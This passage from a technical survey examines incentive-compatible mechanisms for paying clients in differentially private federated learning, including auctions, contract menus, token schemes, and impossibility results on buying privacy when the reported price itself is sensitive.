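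JSAM's published guarantee is Bayesian, but the scheme could offer a stronger one at no extra average cost. Xu and colleagues' proof that ε falls as a client's virtual cost rises holds for every fixed set of other clients' reports. If the server computes the area in the payment formula from the actual reports instead of averages, honesty is therefore each client's best choice whatever the others report. The server still needs the distribution of types to work out virtual costs, but an error there would make its choices more expensive without making lying profitable. It would also have to solve the problem again for a range of higher reports to find each client's area, because the published algorithm returns only the probabilities and the values of ε.

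### A cut-off that the winners cannot move

The basic auction of Sun and colleagues is simpler than JSAM because it gives every winner the same ε, and its guarantee is easy to check by hand. It sorts the n clients by reported cost v, from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, vₙ. It then picks the largest k for which vₖ/(n − k) is at most B/k, where B is the server's budget. The k clients with the lowest reported costs win. Each gets ε = 1/(n − k) and is paid the smaller of B/k and vₖ₊₁/(n − k).

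With five clients whose costs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a budget of 9, the test passes for three winners, because 3/2 is less than 9/3, and fails for four, because 4/1 is more than 9/4. So three clients win with ε = 0.5, and each receives 4/2 = 2, which depends on the fourth client's report and not on their own. If the fourth client claimed a cost of 0.5, it would win but receive only 1.5 for a privacy cost of 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is the area formula for a curve with one step, where ε stays at 0.5 up to the cut-off of 4 and each winner receives 0.5 times the cut-off.

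### Auctions designed by neural networks

A cut-off auction treats all winners alike, and a formula like JSAM's requires a known distribution of types. Since 2021 several groups have instead trained neural networks to set ε and payments. *FL-Market* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021) proposes a marketplace where a buyer purchases one noisy combined gradient per training round. Each data owner's bid contains the size of its dataset, the largest privacy loss it will accept, and a function that gives its price for every level of loss. The marketplace divides each owner's limit into eight steps, then uses one network to choose a step for each owner and another to divide the budget among them. It then weights the gradients to balance noise against bias, much as JSAM does.

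Zheng and colleagues use the dominant-strategy definition of truthfulness, but their networks only approximate it. Training penalises regret, the most an owner could gain by bidding falsely. In tests on computer-network intrusion records, with ten bidders per round, regret averaged 4 to 6% of the owner's privacy cost, compared with 82 to 94% under RegretNet, the earlier general-purpose method they adapted. Payments also fell short of owners' costs by about 3% on average. For owners who will sell either their whole limit or nothing, Zheng and colleagues also give an exactly truthful cut-off auction.

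MFG-RegretNet, the neural version of Sun and colleagues' auction, gives each network the average of all bids as an extra input, so the computation needed to run the auction grows only linearly with the number of clients. With 500 clients it was 90 to 100 times faster than the alternatives, but those took only about 0.15 seconds per round, which is little time when each client also has to train a model.

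The payment rule is harder to defend. The network sets each client's payment at a fraction, between 0 and 1, of its bid. This design comes from auctions in which the bidders are buyers, and an honest buyer who pays less than its bid cannot lose money. Here the bidders are sellers, so a client that honestly reports its privacy cost and receives only a fraction of it does lose money. The rule also rewards inflated bids, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and only the regret penalty in training counteracts this. They estimate regret with a 25-step search for profitable lies, and a client that searches longer might find a more profitable lie.

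In their comparison of auctions, with a budget of 50 per round, a larger total payment counts as a success, even though it is a cost to the server.

| Auction | Paid to clients | Clients' privacy cost | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cut-off auction | 8.2 | 4.1 | 36.8% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 12.8 | 36.6% |
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 12.8 | 36.0% |
| No privacy noise | | | 36.7% |

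The privacy cost in the table is the payment minus the clients' reported surplus. The cut-off auction pays twice the privacy cost, as the virtual cost predicts for evenly spread types, while MFG-RegretNet pays almost four times. The extra payment did not improve accuracy. None of the auctions in the table did noticeably worse than training without noise. This is surprising because Sun and colleagues' formula requires noise with σ of about 0.62 on every model weight, even at ε = 5, the weakest protection they allow. Since that much noise did no visible harm, the test cannot show which auction buys more useful updates.

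### Menus in place of reports

The server can also get the same result without asking clients for their types. In the worked example, it could post a price list that offers e − e²/2 for a privacy loss of e. A client with cost c then chooses e to maximise e − e²/2 − ce, which gives e = 1 − c. The client with c = 0.4 picks 0.6 and receives 0.42, as it would by reporting honestly. Economists call such a list a menu of contracts, and a client's choice from it reveals the client's type.

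*Pain-FL* (Sun, Che and colleagues, 2021) designs menus of contracts for phones and other mobile devices. Each contract specifies a level of privacy protection and a payment. In each round, a worker agrees to a contract and adds the corresponding noise. The paper derives the best contracts both for a server that knows the workers' types and for one that does not, subject to a budget, voluntary participation and incentive compatibility.

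An example with two types of worker shows how those versions differ. Suppose the server wants ε = 0.75 from a worker whose cost is 0.25 per unit of ε, and ε = 0.25 from a worker whose cost is 0.75 per unit. If the server knows each worker's cost per unit, it pays each of them 0.1875, which just covers their total cost. If it doesn't, the low-cost worker could take the other contract and gain 0.1875 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125. To keep that worker in the intended contract, the server must pay at least 0.1875 + 0.125 = 0.3125 for it. The total payment rises from 0.375 to 0.5, and the high-cost worker still gains nothing.

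Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Differential-Private Federated Learning*, derive contract menus for both discrete and continuous client types. They also note that the server can hardly guarantee that clients have added the expected noise, a problem most of this literature overlooks. They present the contracts as an incentive for clients both to reveal their attitudes to privacy and to contribute as desired. But a menu alone can only get clients to reveal their attitudes, because a client may sign the best-paid contract and then add more noise than it allows.

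### Tokens that need no report

In the token scheme of *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, clients earn more tokens for a higher ε, and the rules steer all clients to the same level, ε_a. The server does not ask about privacy costs or spend money.

1. The updated model costs C tokens. Tokens expire after n rounds, and a client may not train on a model more than n rounds old.
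2. A client that uses ε_a earns C/n tokens per round, which is just enough to buy the model every n rounds.
3. A client with a smaller ε cannot afford the model in time and drops out.
4. A client with a larger ε loses more privacy and gets nothing for its spare tokens, so every client that stays chooses exactly ε_a.

Clients leave once the model stops improving enough to justify their privacy loss, and the paper finds that n = 1 keeps them in longest. The server does not need to know how sensitive each client is, but it cannot tailor the noise to each client, so very sensitive clients leave and those who care little about privacy give up no more of it than the rest.

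In a 50-round MNIST experiment with three clients, all three stayed for every round at ε = 15, but they quit after round 42 at ε = 17 and after round 10 at ε = 25. These results are weak evidence about real organisations, because they depend on the formulas the experimenters chose for how much clients value the model and how much they mind losing privacy, which were the same for every client. With ten clients at ε = 20, training stopped at round 28, but it continued when the clients were split into two groups that took turns, because each client then got two rounds of improvement for one round of privacy loss. Even ε = 15 offers very little protection, since e^15 is more than three million.

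### Honesty depends on obedience

The auctions described here, and the token scheme, assume that clients add the noise that matches their ε. Zheng and colleagues explicitly allow clients to bid falsely but assume that they follow the protocol afterwards. The proof that clients report honestly relies on this assumption.

In the example with pay (1 − r²)/2 for a report of r, the client with c = 0.4 gains 0.18 by being honest and obedient. If it can send pure noise undetected, it loses no privacy whatever it reports, so its best report is r = 0, which pays the maximum of 0.5. The same is true for every other client. The server then learns nothing about types and pays the maximum for useless updates. The same lie defeats the cut-off auction and the menu, since each pays a client for a promise about how much noise it will add.

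A distance penalty like Hong and Duan's could discourage clients from adding extra noise, but it is hard to combine with the auction. If privacy loss is measured as 1/σ and the expected penalty is a rate times σ², a client with cost c adds the noise that matches its assigned ε only when the rate is cε³/2. That rate is zero for a client that reports c = 0, so a sensitive client could report 0, collect 0.5 and add as much noise as it liked. The server needs a charge that rises steeply once the distance exceeds the level implied by the target. It can measure the distance precisely enough for this when updates have many entries and the clients' updates are nearly the same before noise is added.

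*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) analyses a check of this kind for ordinary data sales. Sellers report a price per record and the variance of their data, where a lower variance means more information. The buyer scores each seller by price times variance. The lowest score wins, and the winner is paid the price per record at which its score would equal the runner-up's. Suppose seller A has a cost of 2 per record and a variance of 4, for a score of 8, and seller B has a cost of 5 and a variance of 1, for a score of 5. If both report truthfully, B wins and receives 8 per record. But if A falsely claims a variance of 1, its score falls to 2, and it wins and receives 5 per record for data that cost it 2.

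To prevent this, the buyer tests the delivered data and cancels the contract if they are clearly worse than the claim. Hu and colleagues prove that a lenient test is enough. With such a test, each seller has an almost truthful report that is approximately the best reply to any reports the others make. This report slightly understates quality and adds a small mark-up to the price. Both distortions vanish as the buyer purchases more records.

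The result suggests that an auction can handle hidden quality as well as hidden cost, but two of its conditions are hard to meet in federated learning. Hu and colleagues assume that the quality of each seller's data is fixed, whereas a client can choose how much noise to add after it wins. They also assume that the buyer inspects the records. A server that sees only updates could cancel an honest hospital's contract because its patients are unusual, and a client that returned the old model unchanged would pass the test.

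### Buying from outsiders or sharing among members

The schemes divide the two problems of hidden types and hidden noise as follows.

| Scheme | What the client tells the server | Truthful in what sense | Noise actually added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Its cost | Bayesian | Assumed |
| Sun and colleagues, basic auction | Its cost and privacy budget | Dominant-strategy | Assumed |
| Sun and colleagues, neural auction | The same | Approximate | Assumed |
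| Zheng and colleagues | A price function, a limit and its data size | Approximately dominant-strategy | Assumed |
| Pain-FL | Its choice of contract | Incentive compatible | Promised in the contract |
| Lin and colleagues | Its choice of contract | Described as truthful | Incentive claimed |
| Token scheme | Its ε, but no type | No type to report | Assumed |
| Hong and Duan | Its α | Ex-post in the definition, Bayesian in the analysis | Priced after the fact |

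Payment before training therefore gives the stronger guarantee about reports, while pricing afterwards is the only approach in the table that charges for noise. As published, Hong and Duan's rewards do not secure honest reports, so neither approach yet solves both problems. If something else enforces the noise, such as sealed hardware that adds it automatically, the distance penalty is unnecessary, and a cut-off auction or a short menu is simpler and easier to explain to clients. Without such enforcement, any client willing to send noise can exploit a server that pays in advance.

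The two approaches also suit different organisations. The buyer's rule suits a company that pays phone owners for updates and wants the lowest bill. A group of hospitals has no outside buyer, and its members want the lowest total cost. A mechanism like JSAM would leave out the members with the highest virtual costs, because it treats their privacy as too expensive. The company would lose a few clients among millions, but in a group of five hospitals, the excluded one might be the only one that treats a particular disease.

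## Can a client know its type, and report it safely?

Hong and Duan's prices and the auctions that compete with them are based on the client's type, and they assume that the client knows its type and can report it without harm. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) gives an example of how reporting can cause harm. Alice visits an oncologist and soon afterwards asks a much higher price for her privacy, so anyone who sees the new price can guess that she may have cancer.

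### What a high report gives away

Suppose 10% of the phone users who train a health model have a stigmatised illness, and 80% of those who are ill report high privacy sensitivity, compared with 20% of the other users. A user who reports high sensitivity then has a 31% chance of being ill, and one who reports low sensitivity has a 3% chance.

Noise on the model update does not hide what the report reveals about illness, because the report is a separate message. An ill user is four times as likely as a healthy one to report high sensitivity, so that report alone has a privacy loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 about the illness. If the user adds enough noise to hold the update's ε at 0.5, the total can still reach 1.89, and further noise can reduce only the update's share.

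The server can also infer a client's sensitivity from the noise in its update. Under strong protection the noise is far larger than the clean update, so with a million entries the server can estimate σ to within about 0.1%. It can then detect a client that reports low sensitivity but adds heavy noise.

Clients can learn each other's reported types from the payments. When the server set each hospital's penalty rate from the other's report, Hospital 1's rate was one minus Hospital 2's reported type, so a rate of 0.25 shows that Hospital 2 reported 0.75. In a larger group, a rate that depends on the sum of the others' reports hides each individual report, unless the other clients pool what they know. Payments for contribution can also leak information. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) warns that scores for how much each record is worth to a model can expose highly sensitive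 information about that record.

### Honesty when the report has a cost

The usual definitions of truthfulness leave this harm out. Sun and colleagues, for instance, count a client's privacy cost as its type times the ε of its update, as if the bid revealed nothing. Let Lᵢ(α̂ᵢ) be the harm to client i when others see its report. The Bayesian condition then becomes

E[Cᵢ(αᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] + Lᵢ(αᵢ) ≤ E[Cᵢ(α̂ᵢ, α₋ᵢ; α)] + Lᵢ(α̂ᵢ) for every αᵢ and α̂ᵢ.

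Payments that make truthful reporting optimal can stop doing so once the report itself exposes the client. In the auction where a client that reports r gets ε = 1 − r and pay of (1 − r²)/2, reporting r instead of the true cost c lowers the client's gain by (r − c)²/2. Suppose that reporting r also harms the client by 0.1r, because others read a high report as a sign of illness. The client now does best by reporting c − 0.1. With c = 0.4 it reports 0.3, which loses 0.005 in the auction and avoids 0.01 of exposure harm. Under a smooth payment rule, some understatement benefits the client however small the exposure harm is, because a slight enough understatement loses less in the auction than it saves in exposure.

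The server could make honest reporting the best choice again by adding 0.1r to the pay, but only if exposure harms every client equally. If ill clients lose 0.2r and healthy ones lose nothing, adding 0.2r keeps ill clients honest but leads healthy ones to overstate their types by 0.2.

In a cut-off auction, many reports give a client the same result, so even a slight concern about exposure determines which one it sends. In the earlier example with costs from 1 to 5 and three winners, the client with a cost of 4 gets nothing for any report above 3. If it reports 3.1 to look less sensitive, each winner receives 1.55 instead of 2.

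A differentially private mechanism can still give people a reason to lie about their type. *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011) describes a counterexample by David Xiao, in which a mechanism is differentially private and truthful for people who ignore privacy, yet people who value privacy may do better by lying. Differential privacy limits what a person can gain by honesty as much as what they can gain by lying, so a small loss of privacy can make lying the better choice. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a survey, illustrates this with a choice between two sandwiches. If both preferences are equally likely and the person always gets the sandwich they ask for, an honest order reveals one bit of information about them, while a random order reveals none.

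*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) describes cases where people still do best by reporting honestly even though they value privacy. One is an election between two candidates in which the organiser adds a random number to the vote margin and announces only the winner.

1. If her vote does not change the winner, lying changes nothing. Her privacy cost stays the same too, because it depends on the announced winner and on how much any vote of hers could have affected the result.
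2. If her vote does change the winner, lying elects the candidate she likes less. The most she can save in privacy is twice the largest privacy cost of any result.

Suppose a voter values a win for her candidate at 1 and her privacy loss from any result is at most 2ε. She is then honest if 4ε is at most 1, so ε = 0.25 is small enough. At that ε, the random number reduces the number of satisfied voters by fewer than four on average, whether a hundred or a million people vote.

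The argument requires that a lie either changes nothing or noticeably lowers the liar's payoff. A server can get closer to this by letting clients report only a few possible values. If the auction above allows only 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and clients' costs take only those values, a lie of one step lowers the payoff by 0.02. Clients then stay honest as long as exposure costs them less than 0.1 per unit of r. The argument also requires the organiser of the election to keep the votes secret, and clients who add noise because they distrust a federated learning server may not trust it to keep their reports secret.

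### Ghosh and Roth's two models

Ghosh and Roth study an analyst who wants to count how many of n people have some condition. A hospital already holds each person's answer, so a person can lie only about c, their price per unit of privacy loss. The analyst must pay each person at least cε for an ε-differentially private use of their answer.

In the insensitive value model, only the answer is private, and the analyst may use the reported prices freely. Ghosh and Roth prove that good estimates need data from almost everyone. For example, to count the cases among 1,000 people to within 50, the analyst must buy an ε of at least 0.005 from at least 800 of them. The problem is then an ordinary auction to buy the same quantity from many sellers. Ghosh and Roth's auction for a fixed budget is the cut-off auction that Sun and colleagues use as their basic mechanism. It is truthful, and no other truthful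 auction of this type that pays all sellers the same price is more accurate. A second auction meets a fixed accuracy target at the lowest price of any such auction.

In the sensitive value model, the reported price is private too. Ghosh and Roth prove that no mechanism can then satisfy all of these conditions:

- People report their prices directly, and a price can be arbitrarily high.
- Every person receives at least the cost of their privacy loss.
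- Differential privacy, with δ = 0, covers both the answer and the price, and an observer sees the estimate and the total payment.
- The estimate is off by less than n/2 at least two thirds of the time.
- The total payment is finite.

The proof takes four steps.

1. An estimate this accurate must usually differ between a group in which nobody has the condition and one in which everybody does. Differential privacy limits how much the answers can change the result, so the privacy losses must add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29.
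2. If everyone's price is a million, the analyst must therefore pay at least 287,000 in total.
3. With δ = 0, a result that is impossible for one set of reports is impossible for every set, since any multiple of zero is zero. A total below 287,000 is therefore impossible even when everyone's price is 1.
4. The same reasoning works for a price of a billion or any larger number, so no finite total is possible.

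The third step fails when δ is above zero, as it is with the Gaussian noise common in federated learning. The proof also needs the total payment to be visible. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) removes both limitations, but its proof adds the condition that people who do not care about privacy have no reason to lie.

Let P be the most that anyone is paid when nobody cares about privacy. A person who puts a very high price on their privacy can also be paid at most P, because otherwise an indifferent person would claim the same price. They will therefore take part only if the result barely depends on their data. We can turn a group where nobody has the condition being counted into one where everybody does, one person at a time. Each person first gains the condition together with a very high price, and then the price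 drops back to zero. For 100 people this takes 200 steps, each of which can change the probability of any result by less than 1/600. The total change is less than 1/3, which is too small for an accurate count. The analyst therefore cannot learn anything useful, even when nobody in the group cares about privacy.

Hong and Duan's model avoids the theorem by limiting the types. Privacy loss adds directly to a client's cost, and α is at most 1, so a unit of privacy loss never costs a client more than one unit of money. The server could pay every client at that rate. Ghosh and Roth point out that under such a limit, people whose true price is higher stay out, which biases the result in a way nobody can measure. In a health model, the people who stay out may be those with the illness.

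### Ways around the impossibility

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, keep unlimited prices but assume that everyone knows how prices are distributed among ill and healthy people. Suppose that healthy people's prices are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and ill people's between 0 and 4. The analyst offers everybody one contract, which pays 0.5ε on average to those who turn out to be healthy and 2ε to those who turn out to be ill. Half of each group accepts, so a person's answer to the offer reveals nothing about their health. If 100 people are ill, about 50 of them accept, and the analyst doubles that number. (The analyst could turn this contract into a direct request for prices, as the revelation principle allows, but would then learn something about people who receive no compensation.)

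The guarantee depends on knowing the distributions exactly. If ill people's prices range up to 8, only a quarter of them accept, and the analyst counts 50 cases instead of 100. If 10% of people are ill, 14% of those who refuse are ill, compared with 5% of those who accept, so refusing now suggests illness.

Fleischer and Lyu also add noise to the payments, because anyone who saw a payment of 2ε would know that the recipient was ill. At ε = 0.5, the average payment in the example is 0.25 for healthy people and 1 for ill people, but the noise has a scale of 1.5, so about 42% of the healthy people who accept would owe the analyst money. The contract also requires the analyst to check the data of those who accept, which a federated learning server cannot do.

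In *Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012), a surveyor offers random passers-by a fixed payment instead of asking them to name a price. If too few accept, the surveyor raises the payment and tries new people. To estimate a proportion to within 0.1, the surveyor approaches 10,000 people in the first round and stops once a noisy count of acceptances reaches 98.75% of the people approached in a round.

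However, refusing may also reveal something, and the surveyor does not compensate people who refuse. Someone may even accept a bad offer because refusing looks worse. The method therefore does not guarantee individual rationality for people who refuse. It guarantees only that people accept every offer that leaves them no worse off. This makes it better suited to federated learning with millions of phone users than with five hospitals.

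Nissim and colleagues assume instead that the illness can only raise a person's price, and that people mind revealing their price only because it may reveal the illness. With 1,000 people, a budget of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, their analyst pays 1 to everyone with a price of 5 or less and uses their data. The analyst pays everyone else nothing and counts them as healthy. An ill person with a price of 10 loses no privacy, because a healthy person with that price or a lower one would also count as healthy. If 30 of 100 ill people have prices above 5, the estimate is about 70, with noise of around 10.

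Truthfulness holds only for people with prices of 5 or less, but the others can throw off the estimate by at most their number. Nissim and colleagues prove that, even under their assumption, no truthful and voluntary mechanism with finite payments can be accurate for every possible set of prices. Outsiders must not see individual payments, because a payment of zero reveals a price above 5.

*Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014) explains why it is hard to do without secret payments. Anyone who sees that a person accepted a payment learns that the person's cost is lower than that payment. The paper's survey scores each person's answers against other people's. It never asks people for their costs and needs only a rough upper limit on them.

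### Hiding the type from the server

Most of these methods require clients to trust whoever runs them. In federated learning that is the server, which may be the party clients most want to keep information from.

*Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (2023) studies a planner who sees only reports that have passed through random noise, so a person can always blame a revealing report on chance. With two types, the client's device could flip the report a quarter of the time. In the phone example, a user reported as highly sensitive would then have a 17% chance of being ill instead of 31%, and one reported as insensitive would have a 6% chance instead of 3%. But the flips halve what a client gains by being honest and make the server set the wrong target noise for a quarter of its clients.

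*PrivAim* (2022) applies the idea to a federated learning auction. It uses differential privacy to hide clients' model updates and true costs from an untrusted server, which picks clients with good data and low costs without seeing their true bids. The mechanism guarantees only approximate truthfulness. In experiments, it improved social welfare by at least 21% and model accuracy by at least 6% over earlier methods.

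Hiding each report separately may not protect a client's type when types are correlated. *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) considers a seller who must learn nothing from a buyer's own report. If all buyers value the product equally, the seller can work out one buyer's valuation from the others' reports. Similarly, if a data breach has made every hospital in a region more cautious, honest reports from four of them reveal a good deal about a fifth.

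### Is there a stable type to report?

In theory, a client can calculate its type. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any later event, including being refused insurance or a job. Ghosh and Roth therefore measure the cost of privacy loss by its effect on a person's expected future. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of an event that would cost $50,000. With ε = 0.5, taking part could raise that chance to at most 1.65%, which adds up to $324 to the patient's expected loss. For small ε, this maximum is about $500 per unit of ε, which would be the patient's type.

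However, cε is an upper limit on a client's privacy loss. Nissim and colleagues give an example in which one person's answer affects the result only if a noisy count of everyone else's answers is zero. The formal ε is the same as if the answer always mattered, but the person's actual risk is tiny if the count is almost never zero. They argue that people can rarely know their exact loss, and that Ghosh and Roth's auctions are no longer truthful when cε is only a limit. In the example with five clients, suppose the client with c = 5 loses only half the limit. It gets nothing if it reports 5, but if it reports 2.5, it wins and receives 1.5 for a privacy loss of 1.25.

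People's privacy choices also depend on how the choice is framed. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) tested this with about 350 shoppers at a mall, using a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous and a $12 card that linked them to the shopper's name. When offered a swap, 52% of shoppers who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only 10% of those who started with the $12 card switched to the anonymous one. Depending on which card they started with, about half or a tenth of shoppers valued anonymity at $2 or more.

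In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed about 2,400 Americans and found a wider gap. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would want $80 a month to give others access to it. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than the shoppers' choices.

The same client might report a much lower type under Hong and Duan's pricing scheme, which charges for extra privacy, than in an auction, which pays clients to give privacy up. Hong and Duan treat the type as a constant, but a server that learned it from past projects that paid clients for their privacy could be badly wrong in a new project that charges for it.

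Clients must also understand what ε means. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart et al., 2023) tested explanations of ε in a survey of 963 people about a hypothetical request for data. People understood their risk better when the explanation gave the odds of a leak than when it left ε out, and they were less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker. So people can respond sensibly to ε if the server states it as odds, but this is far from showing that they have a fixed price per unit of ε, which is what a single number c represents.

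### Hospitals and banks

Organisations have some advantages over the individuals tested in these experiments. A hospital can ask lawyers and insurers to estimate the cost of a leak, then record its reasoning and reuse it. Its type also reveals less about any one patient, since one record among 10,000 hardly changes it. The report could still reveal something about the hospital itself, such as a recent breach or a clinic for a stigmatised disease. A bank may likewise not want rivals to learn of a breach.

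An organisation's type may also be unstable. In interviews, Kuo and colleagues found different views on privacy within the same organisation, so the type it reports may depend on who fills in the form. A provider in the Swedish pilot that followed the regulator's change of view would also have changed its type, even though its patients and data were the same.

A flat charge for noise avoids most of these problems, because the server needs only the average type. Clients could report once, with each device flipping its client's answer with a probability of one in four. If 40% of the reported answers are "high", the true share is about 30%. With 1,000 clients, the typical error is about three percentage points, and one client's answer has almost no effect on the price. With five hospitals, the error is about 44 points, so they would have to negotiate the rate.
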